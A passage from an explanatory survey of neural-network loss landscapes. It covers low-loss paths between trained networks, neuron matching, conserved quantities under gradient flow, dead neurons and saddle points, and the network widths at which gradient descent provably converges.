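Training had also made the main test easier. At widths of 32 or more, every trained network had at least four inactive neurons, so the path from the proof could use them without merging any neurons. To test the merging step, Baturin split the active neurons into copies until every neuron was active, and moved the copies slightly apart when there were two or four inputs. Freeing four neurons then raised the loss by up to 0.0137, hundreds of times the largest rise in the main test. A lower path might exist for these networks, but the comparison shows that the main result depended heavily on the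 kind of network that training produced.

### From image classifiers to generative models

Two papers from 2018 made low-loss paths between trained networks widely known. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues) adapted a method that chemists use to find reaction paths. The method places a row of intermediate networks, called pivots, on the straight line between two trained networks, trains them while keeping them spread out along the path, and then adds pivots where the loss is still high. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues) chose the form of the path in advance, either a smooth curve or two straight segments joined at a bend, and trained the point that sets the curve or bend to lower the average loss along the path. Both papers connected standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10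 and CIFAR-100 with little change in training or test performance along the paths.

In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) extended the search to a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, and NanoCLIP, which learns to match photographs with their captions. They trained two copies of each from different random seeds, using photographs of flowers for the diffusion model.

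The method walks from one network towards the other in thousands of small steps, each of which moves only some of the layers. Averaging independently trained weights reduces their variance, so the method rescales each layer to restore its original variance and then trains the network until its loss is low again. More layers start moving as the walk proceeds, in an order that follows the architecture. In the diffusion model, the outermost layers of its two symmetrical halves move first. The walk took 59 hours on one graphics processor for the diffusion model and 77 hours for NanoCLIP.

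For comparison, Yao and colleagues also ran Draxler and colleagues' method, with 11 trainable pivots between the endpoints.

| Highest loss on the path | Pivot method | Step-by-step method |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, training | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Diffusion model, test | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| NanoCLIP, training | 6.69 | 0.09 |

The NanoCLIP row shows why a failed search is not evidence of a barrier. With the pivot method, the training loss reached 6.69 and training accuracy fell to 5 per cent, but the other method found a path for the same task on which accuracy never fell below 95 per cent.

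Networks along a path of low training loss can still differ in quality. The diffusion model's test loss reached 0.15 on the way, then settled at about 0.04. Yao and colleagues also generated 1,000 images from each of 41 networks along the path. The intermediate networks had about the same training loss as the endpoints, but their images were generally worse by a standard measure of quality.

These paths have no mathematical certificate. For NanoCLIP, the researchers checked 20 points between each pair of consecutive steps and found a maximum training loss less than 5.3 per cent above the highest they had already seen. The walk also stops slightly short of the target network. On a straight segment across the remaining gap, the diffusion model's training loss reached 0.038, compared with a maximum of 0.034 on the rest of the path.

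### Straight lines after matching neurons

Two networks can learn similar features but store them in different positions within a layer. Averaging their weights then mixes unrelated neurons, which partly explains why the loss is high on the straight segment between them. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that reordering one network's neurons to match the other's would remove most of this barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with an algorithm called Git Re-Basin, but *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reports that it worked only for networks with a particular kind of normalisation and 16 to 32 times the usual width.

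A line drawn after matching neurons ends at a reordered copy of the second network. The copy computes the same function and has the same loss, but it can lie in a different piece of the sublevel set, as in the earlier examples with swapped neurons. The line therefore bounds the barrier between the first network and the copy, but it bounds the barrier between the two original networks only if another low-loss path joins the copy to the second network.

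Kiss and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small residual network for images, on CIFAR-10, with 100 networks at each of several widths. They matched the networks in 50 pairs per width and measured test accuracy at 25 points on the line between each pair. At the standard width and twice that width, the loss barriers stayed large even after matching. At greater widths, accuracy rose slightly near both ends of the line before dropping towards the middle. The table shows the average change in test accuracy, in percentage points, at a fixed short distance from the endpoints. The researchers chose that distance using the training data.

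| Width relative to standard | Matched pairs | Unmatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | +0.05 | −0.04 |
| 8 times | +0.12 | −0.04 |
| 16 times | +0.18 | −0.07 |

A gain of 0.18 percentage points is 18 more correct answers on the 10,000 test images. Moving in random directions did not produce this gain, so the effect depends on moving towards another trained network. The study focuses on these small peaks and does not tabulate the barriers in the middle of the lines.

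Matching may be unnecessary if the architecture gives each neuron a fixed role. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, analyse layers whose weights are the sum of a trainable part and a fixed part that is identical in every training run. Fixed factors can also scale the trainable weights. Two neurons with different fixed parts can often compute the same functions, but one may need much larger trainable weights to do so. Training tends to favour small weights, so separate runs should assign the same features to the same neurons.

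For a ReLU layer with Gaussian inputs, one can bound how far the features on the straight line between two runs depart from the weighted average of the endpoint features. Suppose each neuron's trainable part is at most a fraction β of the size of its fixed part. A neuron departs from the average only on inputs where it is active in one run and inactive in the other. These inputs are a fraction of order β of the total, and the error on them is also of order β. The mean squared error is therefore of order β³, and the root-mean-square error is of order β^(3/2). If the network's outputs also stay close to the weighted average of the endpoint outputs, and the loss is convex and Lipschitz, the population loss on the line is at most slightly above the weighted average of the endpoint losses.

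A small β keeps the network close to one with random, untrained features, and Bürgin and colleagues prove that such a network cannot approximate certain targets well. Fixed parts do little to distinguish neurons if the layer's inputs vary in only a few directions. With m neurons and inputs that vary in k directions, the guaranteed difference between the two most similar neurons contains the factor m^(−2/k). For 1,000 neurons, this factor is about 0.87 if k is 100, but one millionth if k is 1.

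### Endpoints chosen by an optimiser

In all these experiments, the endpoints are networks that an optimiser reached from a random start. A sublevel set also contains networks that no ordinary training run would produce, and paths between trained networks provide little evidence about those points. Even trained networks differ depending on the optimiser.

In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared networks trained with AdamW and with Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the singular values of each weight matrix's update. They trained GPT-2 language models with about 30 million parameters on five text datasets, using five random seeds. Before connecting two models, they matched neurons and attention heads and rotated one model's internal signals to fit the other's. They then compared the straight line between the two models with a two-segment path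 whose bend they trained.

| Optimiser for both models | Barrier on the straight line | Barrier with one bend |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.26 to 0.45 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Muon | 0.18 to 0.43 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

The ranges cover the average barriers for the five collections, and the losses are computed on validation text held out from training. Zhang and colleagues measure each barrier as the rise above the weighted average of the endpoint losses, which is at least as large as the rise above the higher endpoint. As with other matched pairs, the path ends at a transformed copy of the second model.

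They also connected a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon, using a larger version with about 50 million parameters. The validation loss was 3.51 at the AdamW end, 3.48 at the Muon end, and between 3.52 and 3.55 at the five intermediate points they report. The spread of the singular values changed gradually along this path but stayed much the same on paths between models trained with the same optimiser.

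A small example in the same paper shows how a survey of trained networks could miss a barrier. If AdamW with weight decay converges, the size of each weight stays below a limit, while Muon limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Zhang and colleagues prove that the networks that fit the training data perfectly within either limit form a connected set when the hidden layer is wide enough. Their counterexample has only two neurons and no biases, and its training set contains the negative of every input.

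All the targets are non-zero, so in a perfect fit, for each input, one neuron must handle that input and the other its negative. As in the earlier example with the inputs 1 and −1, the neurons cannot swap these roles without raising the loss. Perfect fits that divide the inputs differently between the neurons therefore lie in separate pieces of the set of perfect fits.

Zhang and colleagues choose the data and the strength of weight decay so that AdamW's limit allows only one division of the inputs and Muon's allows only a different one. Two solutions from the same optimizer can then be joined by a path of zero loss, after swapping the two neurons in one of them if necessary. But every path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution reaches a loss of at least 1/2, where the loss is half the total squared error. A researcher who trained every network with AdamW and matched their neurons would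 therefore find no barrier.

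## How gradient descent can fail when every sublevel set is connected

Nguyen gives two reasons why connected sublevel sets do not guarantee that gradient descent reaches the lowest loss. Gradient descent can run into a saddle point, and from a bad starting point it can get stuck forever. Both can happen in a network with a single ReLU neuron.

### One ReLU neuron in full

The neuron has no bias and must fit one training sample with input 1 and target 1, so its loss is

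Φ(v, w) = (v·max(0, w) − 1)².

Every sublevel set is connected, as the first section showed.

Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. While w is positive, it changes the two parameters at the rates

v′ = 2(1 − vw)w and w′ = 2(1 − vw)v.

Multiplying the first rate by v and the second by w gives the same number, so v² and w² always change at the same rate. Therefore v² − w² stays constant, and the flow moves along a hyperbola.

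At the starting point (−1, 0.5), the output is −0.5, the loss is 2.25 and v² − w² is 0.75. The output is too low, so the flow raises v. It also lowers w, because v is negative. To fit the sample, v would have to pass through zero, but the flow keeps v² − w² at 0.75, which is impossible when v is zero because v² − w² is then −w². So w reaches zero first, at v = −√0.75 ≈ −0.866. The loss is now 1, the neuron is dead, and the flow stops. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 also gets stuck, because its third step takes w to about −0.16, where the gradient is zero.

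The flow stops there even though keeping w at 0.5 and increasing v from −1 to 2 would have steadily lowered the loss from 2.25 to 0. It does not follow this path because the direction of steepest descent also changes w, at first twice as fast as v.

The same conserved quantity, v² − w², determines the outcome from the other starting points. If v is negative but smaller in magnitude than w, this quantity is negative, so w cannot reach zero. Then v crosses zero and keeps rising until the fit is perfect.

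| Starting point | What gradient flow does | Final loss | Share of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| w < 0 | Does not move | 1 | 1/2 |
| w > 0 and v < −w | Lowers w to zero | 1 | 1/8 |
| w > 0 and v > −w | Reaches vw = 1 | 0 | 3/8 |

If the random starting distribution is rotationally symmetric, as when v and w are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, gradient flow fails with probability 5/8. On the line between the last two regions, where v = −w, the flow converges to the origin, which is a saddle point, but a random start lies on that line with probability zero.

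### Leaky ReLU succeeds with disconnected sets

With leaky ReLU, the sublevel sets below 1 have two pieces, but gradient flow does much better. The difference v² − w² is again constant, now also for negative w. From (−1, 0.5), the flow reaches w = 0 at the same point as before, but the activation still has a slope there, so w becomes negative. If that slope is 0.1, the flow ends at about (−3.22, −3.10), where the output is 1 and the loss is zero.

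Gradient flow fails only from starting points with v = −w, from which it approaches the origin. From all other starting points, it reaches zero loss. The gap between the two pieces doesn't prevent this because each piece contains perfect fits, so the flow can reach one without crossing the gap. Connected sublevel sets are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for gradient flow to succeed.

### Wide networks with only dead neurons

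Extra width does not remove the flat region. Suppose a network with one hidden layer of three ReLU neurons has to fit the inputs 1 and 2 with targets 1 and 3. Three is N + 1, so every sublevel set is connected. Let each neuron start with incoming weight −1, bias −1 and output weight 1. The total inputs are −2 and −3, so all three neurons are dead, the network outputs zero and the average squared error is 5. The following path leads to a perfect fit:

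1. All output weights shrink from 1 to 0. The loss stays at 5, because the features are zero.
2. Neuron 1 moves to weight 1 and bias 0, which gives it the features 1 and 2. Neuron 2 moves to weight 1 and bias −1, which gives it the features 0 and 1. The loss stays at 5, because the output weights are zero.
3. The output weights of neurons 1 and 2 rise together from 0 to 1. When they have reached t, the outputs are t and 3t and the loss is 5(1 − t)², which falls to zero.

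Gradient descent does not move from this starting point because the gradient is zero. The slope with respect to a neuron's output weight is proportional to the neuron's features, which are zero. The slope with respect to an incoming weight or bias has the slope of ReLU as a factor, which is also zero here. The gradient depends only on the loss nearby, and the nearest point at which any of these neurons responds to a sample is about 1.34 away. Using random batches does not help, because the gradient is zero on each sample separately.

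In this example, if the incoming weights and biases are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, each neuron is dead with probability 0.45. All three neurons are dead about 9 per cent of the time, but with 20 neurons the chance that all are dead is about one in nine million. Widening a shallow network therefore makes this failure very unlikely, although the plateau remains.

Depth, by contrast, makes failure more likely. A ReLU layer never outputs negative numbers, so if all the weights and biases of the next layer are negative, that layer outputs zero for every input. Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2020), in *Non-convergence of stochastic gradient descent in the training of deep neural networks*, prove that SGD cannot leave this region of parameter space and that no network in it does better than a constant output. They conclude that SGD fails if depth grows much faster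 than width and the number of random restarts does not grow fast enough.

A layer can be dead at the start of training even when the layers are wide enough for connected sublevel sets. For two training samples, three ReLU neurons in every hidden layer are wide enough at any depth. Each hidden layer after the first then has 12 weights and biases, and if their signs are random, they are all negative with probability 1/4,096. With 10,000 layers, the chance that at least one is dead in this way is about 91 per cent. With ten neurons per layer, the chance for each layer is only about 8 × 10⁻³⁴, which is too small to matter at ordinary depths, but a layer can also die in other ways. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) gives upper and lower bounds on the total probability that a network is dead, and a way to choose starting weights that prevents it.

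A few dead neurons can keep training from reaching the exact minimum. *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2024) gives the argument for one hidden layer. A neuron that is dead at the start receives no gradient and stays dead, but under the paper's assumptions a network with a dead neuron cannot be optimal, because that neuron could be used to reduce the error. If each neuron independently has a 1 per cent chance of starting dead, the probability that a layer of 1,000 neurons starts with no dead neurons is about 0.00004.

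*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2024) extends this to deep ReLU networks and to many optimisers, including Adam. The probability of missing the global minimum approaches 1 at least exponentially fast as the first layer widens. But the theorem assumes that the lowest possible training loss is above zero, and a network with at least N neurons per layer can fit N distinct inputs exactly. The theorem therefore does not apply at the widths that guarantee connected sublevel sets. The paper also stresses that SGD may still reach a loss close to the minimum, which is usually all that practitioners need.

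### Quantities that gradient flow conserves

The constant v² − w² has a counterpart for every ReLU or leaky-ReLU neuron in a larger network. Rescaling a neuron leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in that direction. For a neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weights v, it follows that ‖w‖² and ‖v‖² change at the same rate under gradient flow, and their difference

c = ‖w‖² − ‖v‖²

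keeps its starting value. Any bias counts as an incoming weight. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves this for every neuron of a deep fully connected network and extends the result to convolutional networks. With other activation functions, c can change. According to *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026), the imbalance between neighbouring layers then drifts to the extent that the activation function does not commute with rescaling.

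The paths in the connectedness proofs violate this constraint. Making a neuron inactive (v = 0) while its incoming weights stay fixed raises c to ‖w‖², and then lengthening or shortening those weights changes c further. Gradient flow can make neither change. If c is negative, gradient flow can never make the neuron inactive, because c would be at least zero when v = 0.

Some continuous symmetries of the loss do not restrict training in this way. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, give the example of a linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Four independent continuous transformations of its eight weights leave the output unchanged, but gradient flow conserves only three independent quantities, because rotating the hidden layer adds none. A symmetry gives a conserved quantity if the direction it moves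 the parameters is the gradient of some function, which is not true of the rotation. Nguyen and Montúfar also determine the complete set of conserved quantities for the multi-head attention layers of transformers.

### Confined to a disconnected set

The starting values of c confine gradient flow to a surface in parameter space that depends on neither the data nor the loss. *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino, 2024) shows that, for networks with one hidden layer, this surface can be disconnected when there is only one input or only one output.

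With one output, v is a single number and v² = ‖w‖² − c. If c is negative, v² is at least |c|, so v can never cross zero and keeps the same sign throughout training. If c is positive and there are at least two inputs, v can change sign while w stays away from zero. A network with k neurons of negative c therefore has a surface with 2ᵏ pieces, one for each combination of signs. Pieces with the same number of positive signs contain the same functions with the neurons in a different order. Ten such neurons give 1,024 pieces, but only 11 differ by more than the order of their neurons.

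In the main demonstration, a network of two ReLU neurons without biases is trained to fit the function −(x₁ + x₂) on 8,000 points in the unit square. Both output weights start positive. With c = −0.1 for both neurons, neither weight can change sign, so the network never outputs a negative number. Its mean squared error cannot fall below about 1.17, the error of always outputting zero. Changing the second neuron's c to 0.1 allowed its output weight to turn negative, and the network then learned the function.

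The same obstruction exists at width N + 1 and above, where every sublevel set is connected. If all the neurons have negative c and positive output weights, and the network has no output bias, gradient flow cannot fit a negative target. But when the signs are random, the chance that n output weights are all positive is only 2⁻ⁿ.

Common starting weights rarely make c negative. Kaiming initialisation, a standard scheme for ReLU networks, gives a neuron incoming weights with a total squared length of about 2 and an output weight with variance 2/n in a layer of n neurons. For n = 100 and many inputs, the output weight would have to be about ten standard deviations from zero to make c negative. Nurisso and colleagues also tested the effect on a breast cancer data set by choosing how many neurons had positive c. In networks with two to nine hidden neurons, the average test loss fell as that number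 rose. The improvement depended on how many neurons could change sign, not on their share of the layer.

The sequel, *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues, 2026), covers ReLU networks of any depth and almost any wiring. The surface can be disconnected only if some hidden neuron has a single incoming or a single outgoing connection. A fully connected network with several inputs, several outputs and more than one neuron in each hidden layer has no such neuron, so its surface is always connected. With a single output, each neuron in the last hidden layer has one outgoing connection, and the condition on these neurons is the same as in the shallow case.

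Neurons further upstream can matter in sparser networks. One example has three hidden neurons, and all their signals leave through a single weight. Adding up c over the three neurons cancels the weights between them and leaves the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the square of that exit weight. The result is θ² − 2, where θ is the starting value of one weight. Training found the optimum from θ = √3, where the result is positive, but failed from θ = 1, where it is negative and the exit weight could not change sign.

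These restrictions are exact only for gradient flow on a loss without weight decay. Adam does not conserve c, and gradient descent with finite steps conserves it only approximately. For the single ReLU neuron, one step of size h multiplies v² − w² by 1 − h²g², where g = 2(vw − 1). The first step from (−1, 0.5) with h = 0.1 reduces this difference from 0.75 to about 0.68. If h|g| stays below 1, the difference keeps its sign, so the starts that fail under gradient flow still fail. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) describes this drift as systematic and finds that it leads towards flatter parts of the landscape. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) finds that the conserved quantity changed little relative to the size of the weights in two-layer networks trained with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1.

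### Slow escape from saddles

A saddle rarely traps gradient descent permanently, but it can delay it for longer than is practical to train. A chain of L linear neurons with loss (w₁w₂···w_L − 1)² shows how the delay depends on depth. The origin is a saddle for L = 2 and a flatter saddle for larger L. If all the weights start at the same small positive value s, they initially grow at a rate of about 2s^(L−1). This growth is exponential for two weights, but with more weights it is extremely slow at first and then sudden.

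| Number of weights | Approximate time to grow from 0.01 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 50 |
| 4 | 2,500 |
| 6 | 12,500,000 |

Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 needs about 100 steps per unit of time, so with six weights it would take over a billion steps. These times exclude the slowdown close to the perfect fit. Connected sublevel sets do not shorten them. Freeman and Bruna's theorem shows that every sublevel set is connected when each hidden layer has two linear neurons. But if only one neuron per layer starts with non-zero weights, the flow is exactly the same as in the chain.

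*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) finds that the fastest escape from the origin follows the same two laws in wider linear networks, exponential with one hidden layer and a power law with more. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2018) shows that the number of steps can grow exponentially with depth, and its experiments suggest the same happens in some wider networks.

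Gradient flow converges to a saddle from some starting points, such as those on the line v = −w for one neuron. *Global Convergence Analysis of Deep Linear Networks with A One-neuron Layer* (2022) proves this for certain starting points in deeper linear networks. When the researchers ran gradient descent from such a point with a step size of 0.0005, it stayed near the saddle for a long time, then escaped and reached a global minimum. They suggest that numerical error and the slight imbalance caused by finite steps moved it off the exact path to the saddle.

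Saddles may also explain why some functions are hard to learn even in a favourable landscape. The tree tensor networks in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* have paths to lower loss along which the loss never rises. These networks can represent parity functions, which indicate whether an odd number of some chosen input bits are 1. Yet under a standard model that limits the precision of each gradient, gradient descent cannot learn the whole class of parity functions in a number of steps polynomial in the number of bits.

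For parity on n bits, the paper finds a saddle of order at least n/2 at a half-learned solution. Moving a small distance r from it can lower the loss by at most about r^(n/2). For 40 bits and r = 0.1, that is about 10⁻²⁰, up to a constant factor. The paper suggests that such saddles cause the difficulty but does not prove it. Its results concern the population loss, so they do not rule out a very wide network memorising a finite training set.

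### Drift to infinity

Nguyen illustrates the danger of a bad starting point with a plot of a function whose sublevel sets are all connected, on which gradient flow descends forever towards a value that is too high. A formula with this behaviour is

f(x, y) = e^(−x) + (y³ − 1)².

The second term decreases until y reaches 1 and then increases, and its slope is also zero at y = 0. We can join any two points in a sublevel set by increasing x until the first term is negligible, changing y there, and then decreasing x. Every sublevel set is therefore connected. At y = 1, f approaches 0 as x grows. But if y starts below zero, gradient flow raises it at the rate 6y²(1 − y³), which shrinks so quickly near zero that y never gets past it. As y approaches 0, x grows without limit, so f approaches 1. Gradient flow therefore fails from half of all starting points, even though f has no stationary points.

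In *SAD Neural Networks*, Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025) prove that, for networks with common smooth activation functions, either gradient flow converges to a stationary point or its parameters go to infinity while the loss approaches what they call an asymptotic critical value. In the example above, 1 is such a value. The theorem does not cover ReLU or gradient descent with finite steps, and it does not establish how often the limiting loss is too high.

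Parameters can also go to infinity because training is succeeding. Two softplus neurons with incoming weights h and −h, output weights 4/h² and a suitable output bias approximate x² more closely as h shrinks. At h = 0.01, the output weights are 40,000. No finite setting gives x² exactly, because the output of a softplus network grows at most linearly. Kranz and colleagues prove that if the target is a polynomial of degree two or more, and the network and the data set are large enough, the loss can approach zero but never reach it. Any gradient flow that starts at a low enough loss then goes to infinity while its loss tends to zero. The result requires more samples than the network can fit exactly, so it does not apply to networks wide enough to fit every training set of that size. In their experiments with SGD and Adam, the parameters also grew as the loss fell, including on MNIST.

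It is less clear whether training often drifts towards a loss that is too high. *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that earlier landscape theorems allow paths along which the loss decreases as the parameters go to infinity, but that practical algorithms need not follow these paths. It rules them out by restricting the types of neuron and adding a regulariser.

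## Which starting points are known to lead to a global minimum

In a landscape without bad valleys, every starting point has a path to the lowest loss, or arbitrarily close to it, along which the loss never goes up. For narrower networks, such a path may exist only from most random starting points. Gradient descent need not follow such a path. Theorems that prove it reaches a global minimum require further conditions on the starting point, and often on the data.

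### Paths from random starting points

The earlier theorem of Venturi and colleagues on random hidden weights gives a path along which the loss never increases and ends within λ of the best possible value. A width of order (1/λ)·log(1/(λδ)) is enough for this to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01, that width is a data-dependent constant times about 920 for λ = 0.01, or about 11,500 for λ = 0.001.

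The path changes only the output weights. If we freeze the hidden weights, the loss is convex, so gradient descent on the output weights can reach the same loss as the path. Venturi and colleagues write that training only the output weights generally does worse in practice than training all the weights, which may need fewer neurons for a satisfactory result. How much training all the weights helps at a finite width was an open question.

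Safran and Shamir (2015), in *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks*, find strictly descending paths for ReLU networks of any depth if the starting loss exceeds the zero network's loss. Suppose two training samples both have target 1 and the network outputs −1 on each. The average squared error is 4, and the pairs of outputs with this error form a circle of radius 2.83 around (1, 1). The zero network's outputs, (0, 0), lie inside the circle, so every ray from (0, 0) crosses it exactly once.

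Any route through parameter space to a good network can be changed into one along which the loss falls, however high the loss gets on the original route, as long as the outputs are never all zero. At each point of the route, we multiply the output weights by a positive number that puts the outputs back on the circle, and we shrink the circle slightly as we go. At the end, rescaling the output weights once more brings the loss down to that of the good network. If the starting loss were below that of the zero network, (0, 0) would lie outside the circle and some rays from (0, 0) would miss the circle.

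About half of all random starts meet this condition. Reversing the signs of the output weights gives an equally likely start with the opposite outputs, and the zero network's outputs are midway between the two. By convexity, at least one of the two starts has a higher loss than the zero network, unless both output zero everywhere. Safran and Shamir's lower bound on the probability is ½(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), where n is the number of neurons in the last hidden layer. They call such starts overwhelmingly likely in their introduction, but the bound never exceeds one half. The guarantee also stops applying early in training, since any useful network soon has a lower loss than the zero network. In the earlier one-neuron example, the lowest loss in the bad valley was also below the zero network's.

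### Starting in a good region

For networks with one hidden layer and one output, Safran and Shamir also estimate the chance of starting in a good region. They use the same regions as Boursier and colleagues, in which every neuron keeps its activation pattern and the sign of its output weight. Within a region, the loss is convex in the products of each neuron's output weight and incoming weights. Every sublevel set restricted to the region is therefore connected, and every local minimum in the region has the lowest loss there.

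Suppose the training inputs are linearly independent. A neuron can help to fit a sample if it responds to that sample and its output weight has the sign of the target. Each of these has probability 1/2, so a neuron is no use for a given sample with probability 3/4. With m neurons and N samples, the starting region contains a global minimum with probability at least

1 − N(3/4)ᵐ.

For 100 samples, 33 neurons make this more than 99 per cent. A similar bound holds when the inputs form tight clusters around at most d independent centers, where d is the input dimension, though the region's lowest loss may be slightly above zero. For other data that a small network can fit, the width in the theorem grows exponentially with the dimension of the space that the inputs span.

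Extra neurons can also help when the data is designed to be difficult. Safran and Shamir extend a 1996 construction by Auer, Herbster and Warmuth in which each sample has only one non-zero coordinate. The probability that a single ReLU neuron starts in a good region shrinks exponentially with d, but a network with on the order of log d neurons almost always starts in one. Gradient descent can still leave the region where it starts, and Safran and Shamir stress that their results are purely geometric.

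### Fitting only the output layer

With N or more neurons, the existence proof can serve as a fast training algorithm. For ReLU neurons and distinct inputs, one version works as follows:

1. Project all inputs onto a random direction and sort them by their position along it.
2. Give every neuron this direction as its incoming weights, and choose the biases so that neuron j responds only to sample j and later samples.
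3. The feature matrix is now triangular with a non-zero diagonal. Solve for the output weights one at a time.

For 60,000 samples, the last step takes about 3.6 billion arithmetic operations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The network then fits every training sample exactly, whatever the labels are.

This does not explain ordinary training. The resulting network's output depends only on an image's position along one random line, so there is no reason to expect it to classify new images well. More sensible random features do better, but in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments they still fell far short of full training. Ordinary training also changes all the layers together, and each layer often has far fewer than N neurons.

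### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

To prove that gradient descent arrives, one needs to know that the slope does not vanish too early. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, or PL inequality, supplies this. It requires a constant μ > 0 such that

‖∇Φ(θ)‖² ≥ μ(Φ(θ) − Φ*),

where ∇Φ is the gradient and Φ* is the lowest loss. The further the loss is above its lowest value, the steeper the landscape must be, so every stationary point is a global minimum.

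Under gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate ‖∇Φ‖². The inequality implies that this rate is at least μ times the excess loss, Φ − Φ*, so the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt). Gradient descent with finite steps also converges exponentially if the steps are small enough given the curvature of the loss.

The inequality also limits the total distance the flow can travel from its starting point θ₀ to at most 2√((Φ(θ₀) − Φ*)/μ). It is therefore enough for the inequality to hold in a ball around θ₀ of slightly larger radius, or only along the flow's path.

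For the single ReLU neuron with loss (vw − 1)² where w is positive, the squared gradient is 4(v² + w²) times the loss. No single positive constant makes the inequality hold across the whole parameter plane, because this factor approaches zero at the origin and the gradient is zero for negative w. But if gradient flow starts at v = 0.5 and w = 1, it conserves w² − v² = 0.75, so the factor never falls below 3 and the loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−3t).

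### Very wide networks barely move

In 2018, several groups proved that gradient descent reaches zero training loss in very wide networks from random starts. The simplest setting is in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, where Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) study a hidden layer of m ReLU neurons. The output is

f(x) = (1/√m)(v₁σ(w₁·x) + … + vₘσ(wₘ·x)).

The output weights start as random signs and stay fixed, while the hidden weights start as standard Gaussians and gradient descent trains them.

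Let u be the list of outputs on the N samples and y the list of targets. Under gradient flow the outputs change at the rate

u′ = H(y − u).

H is the N × N matrix whose entry for samples i and j is xᵢ·xⱼ times the fraction of neurons that are active on both. If the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above some positive number, the PL inequality holds along the path and the error shrinks exponentially.

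The proof has to show that the smallest eigenvalue of H is positive at the start and stays positive during training. In the limit of infinite width, this eigenvalue is λ₀, which is positive if no two inputs are parallel. For two inputs of length 1, λ₀ is 0.5 if they are perpendicular, about 0.035 if they are 10 degrees apart, and about 0.003 if they are 1 degree apart. With enough neurons, H is close to its infinite-width limit at a random start. After that, H changes only when neurons begin or stop responding to inputs, and few neurons do so as long as their weights hardly move.

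Because of the factor 1/√m, each neuron has to move less to fit the data as the network gets wider. If m neurons each shift by about 1/√m in a useful direction, their combined effect on the output is of order m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1. Du and colleagues show that a width of order N⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) is enough for the squared error to shrink at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t) with probability at least 1 − δ. For N = 1,000 samples, N⁶ alone is 10¹⁸.

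H is a neural tangent kernel, the matrix that governs how a network's outputs change during training. When this matrix stays almost constant, the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, and researchers call the training lazy.

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extend this kind of result to deep ReLU networks, including convolutional and residual ones. They prove that the loss is almost convex in a sufficiently large neighborhood of a random start. The width must be at least a polynomial in the number of samples, the depth and the inverse of the smallest distance between two inputs, and they acknowledge that their polynomials are large. Zou, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, prove a similar result for binary classification, again by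 showing that the weights stay in a small region around their random start.

### How wide is wide enough

Later work lowered these widths considerably. *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* (2022) requires a width of order N²/λ² for one hidden layer, where λ is a lower bound on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) reports that Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved exponential convergence when the number of parameters exceeds N². For the 60,000 MNIST images, this means 3.6 billion parameters, or about 4.6 million hidden neurons. It also reports that Ji and Telgarsky, using the logistic loss for classification, needed a width that grows only as a power of log N but also depends on how well the kernel separates the classes.

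In deep networks, not every layer has to be so wide. In one setting of *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021), the main condition is that the last hidden layer has slightly more than N³ neurons. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022) proves that, for suitable data and activations, about √N neurons in total, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to keep the kernel's smallest eigenvalue well above zero at a random start. This is about the fewest neurons that can fit N arbitrary targets.

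None of these proofs uses connected sublevel sets. A width of N + 1 is already enough for connectedness, and for squared error and general data, the widths above for one hidden layer are far larger. The proofs depend on the starting weights. If every neuron is dead at the start, H is zero at any width. Random starting weights make this very unlikely, and their scale ensures that the network can fit the data before H changes much.

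### When the neurons do move

If the output is the average of the neurons' contributions, with a factor 1/m instead of 1/√m, each neuron has to move by an amount that does not shrink as the width m grows. The features then change during training, so the kernel argument no longer applies. Chizat and Bach (2018) study the limit of infinitely many neurons, where the network becomes a probability distribution over neurons and the loss is convex in that distribution.

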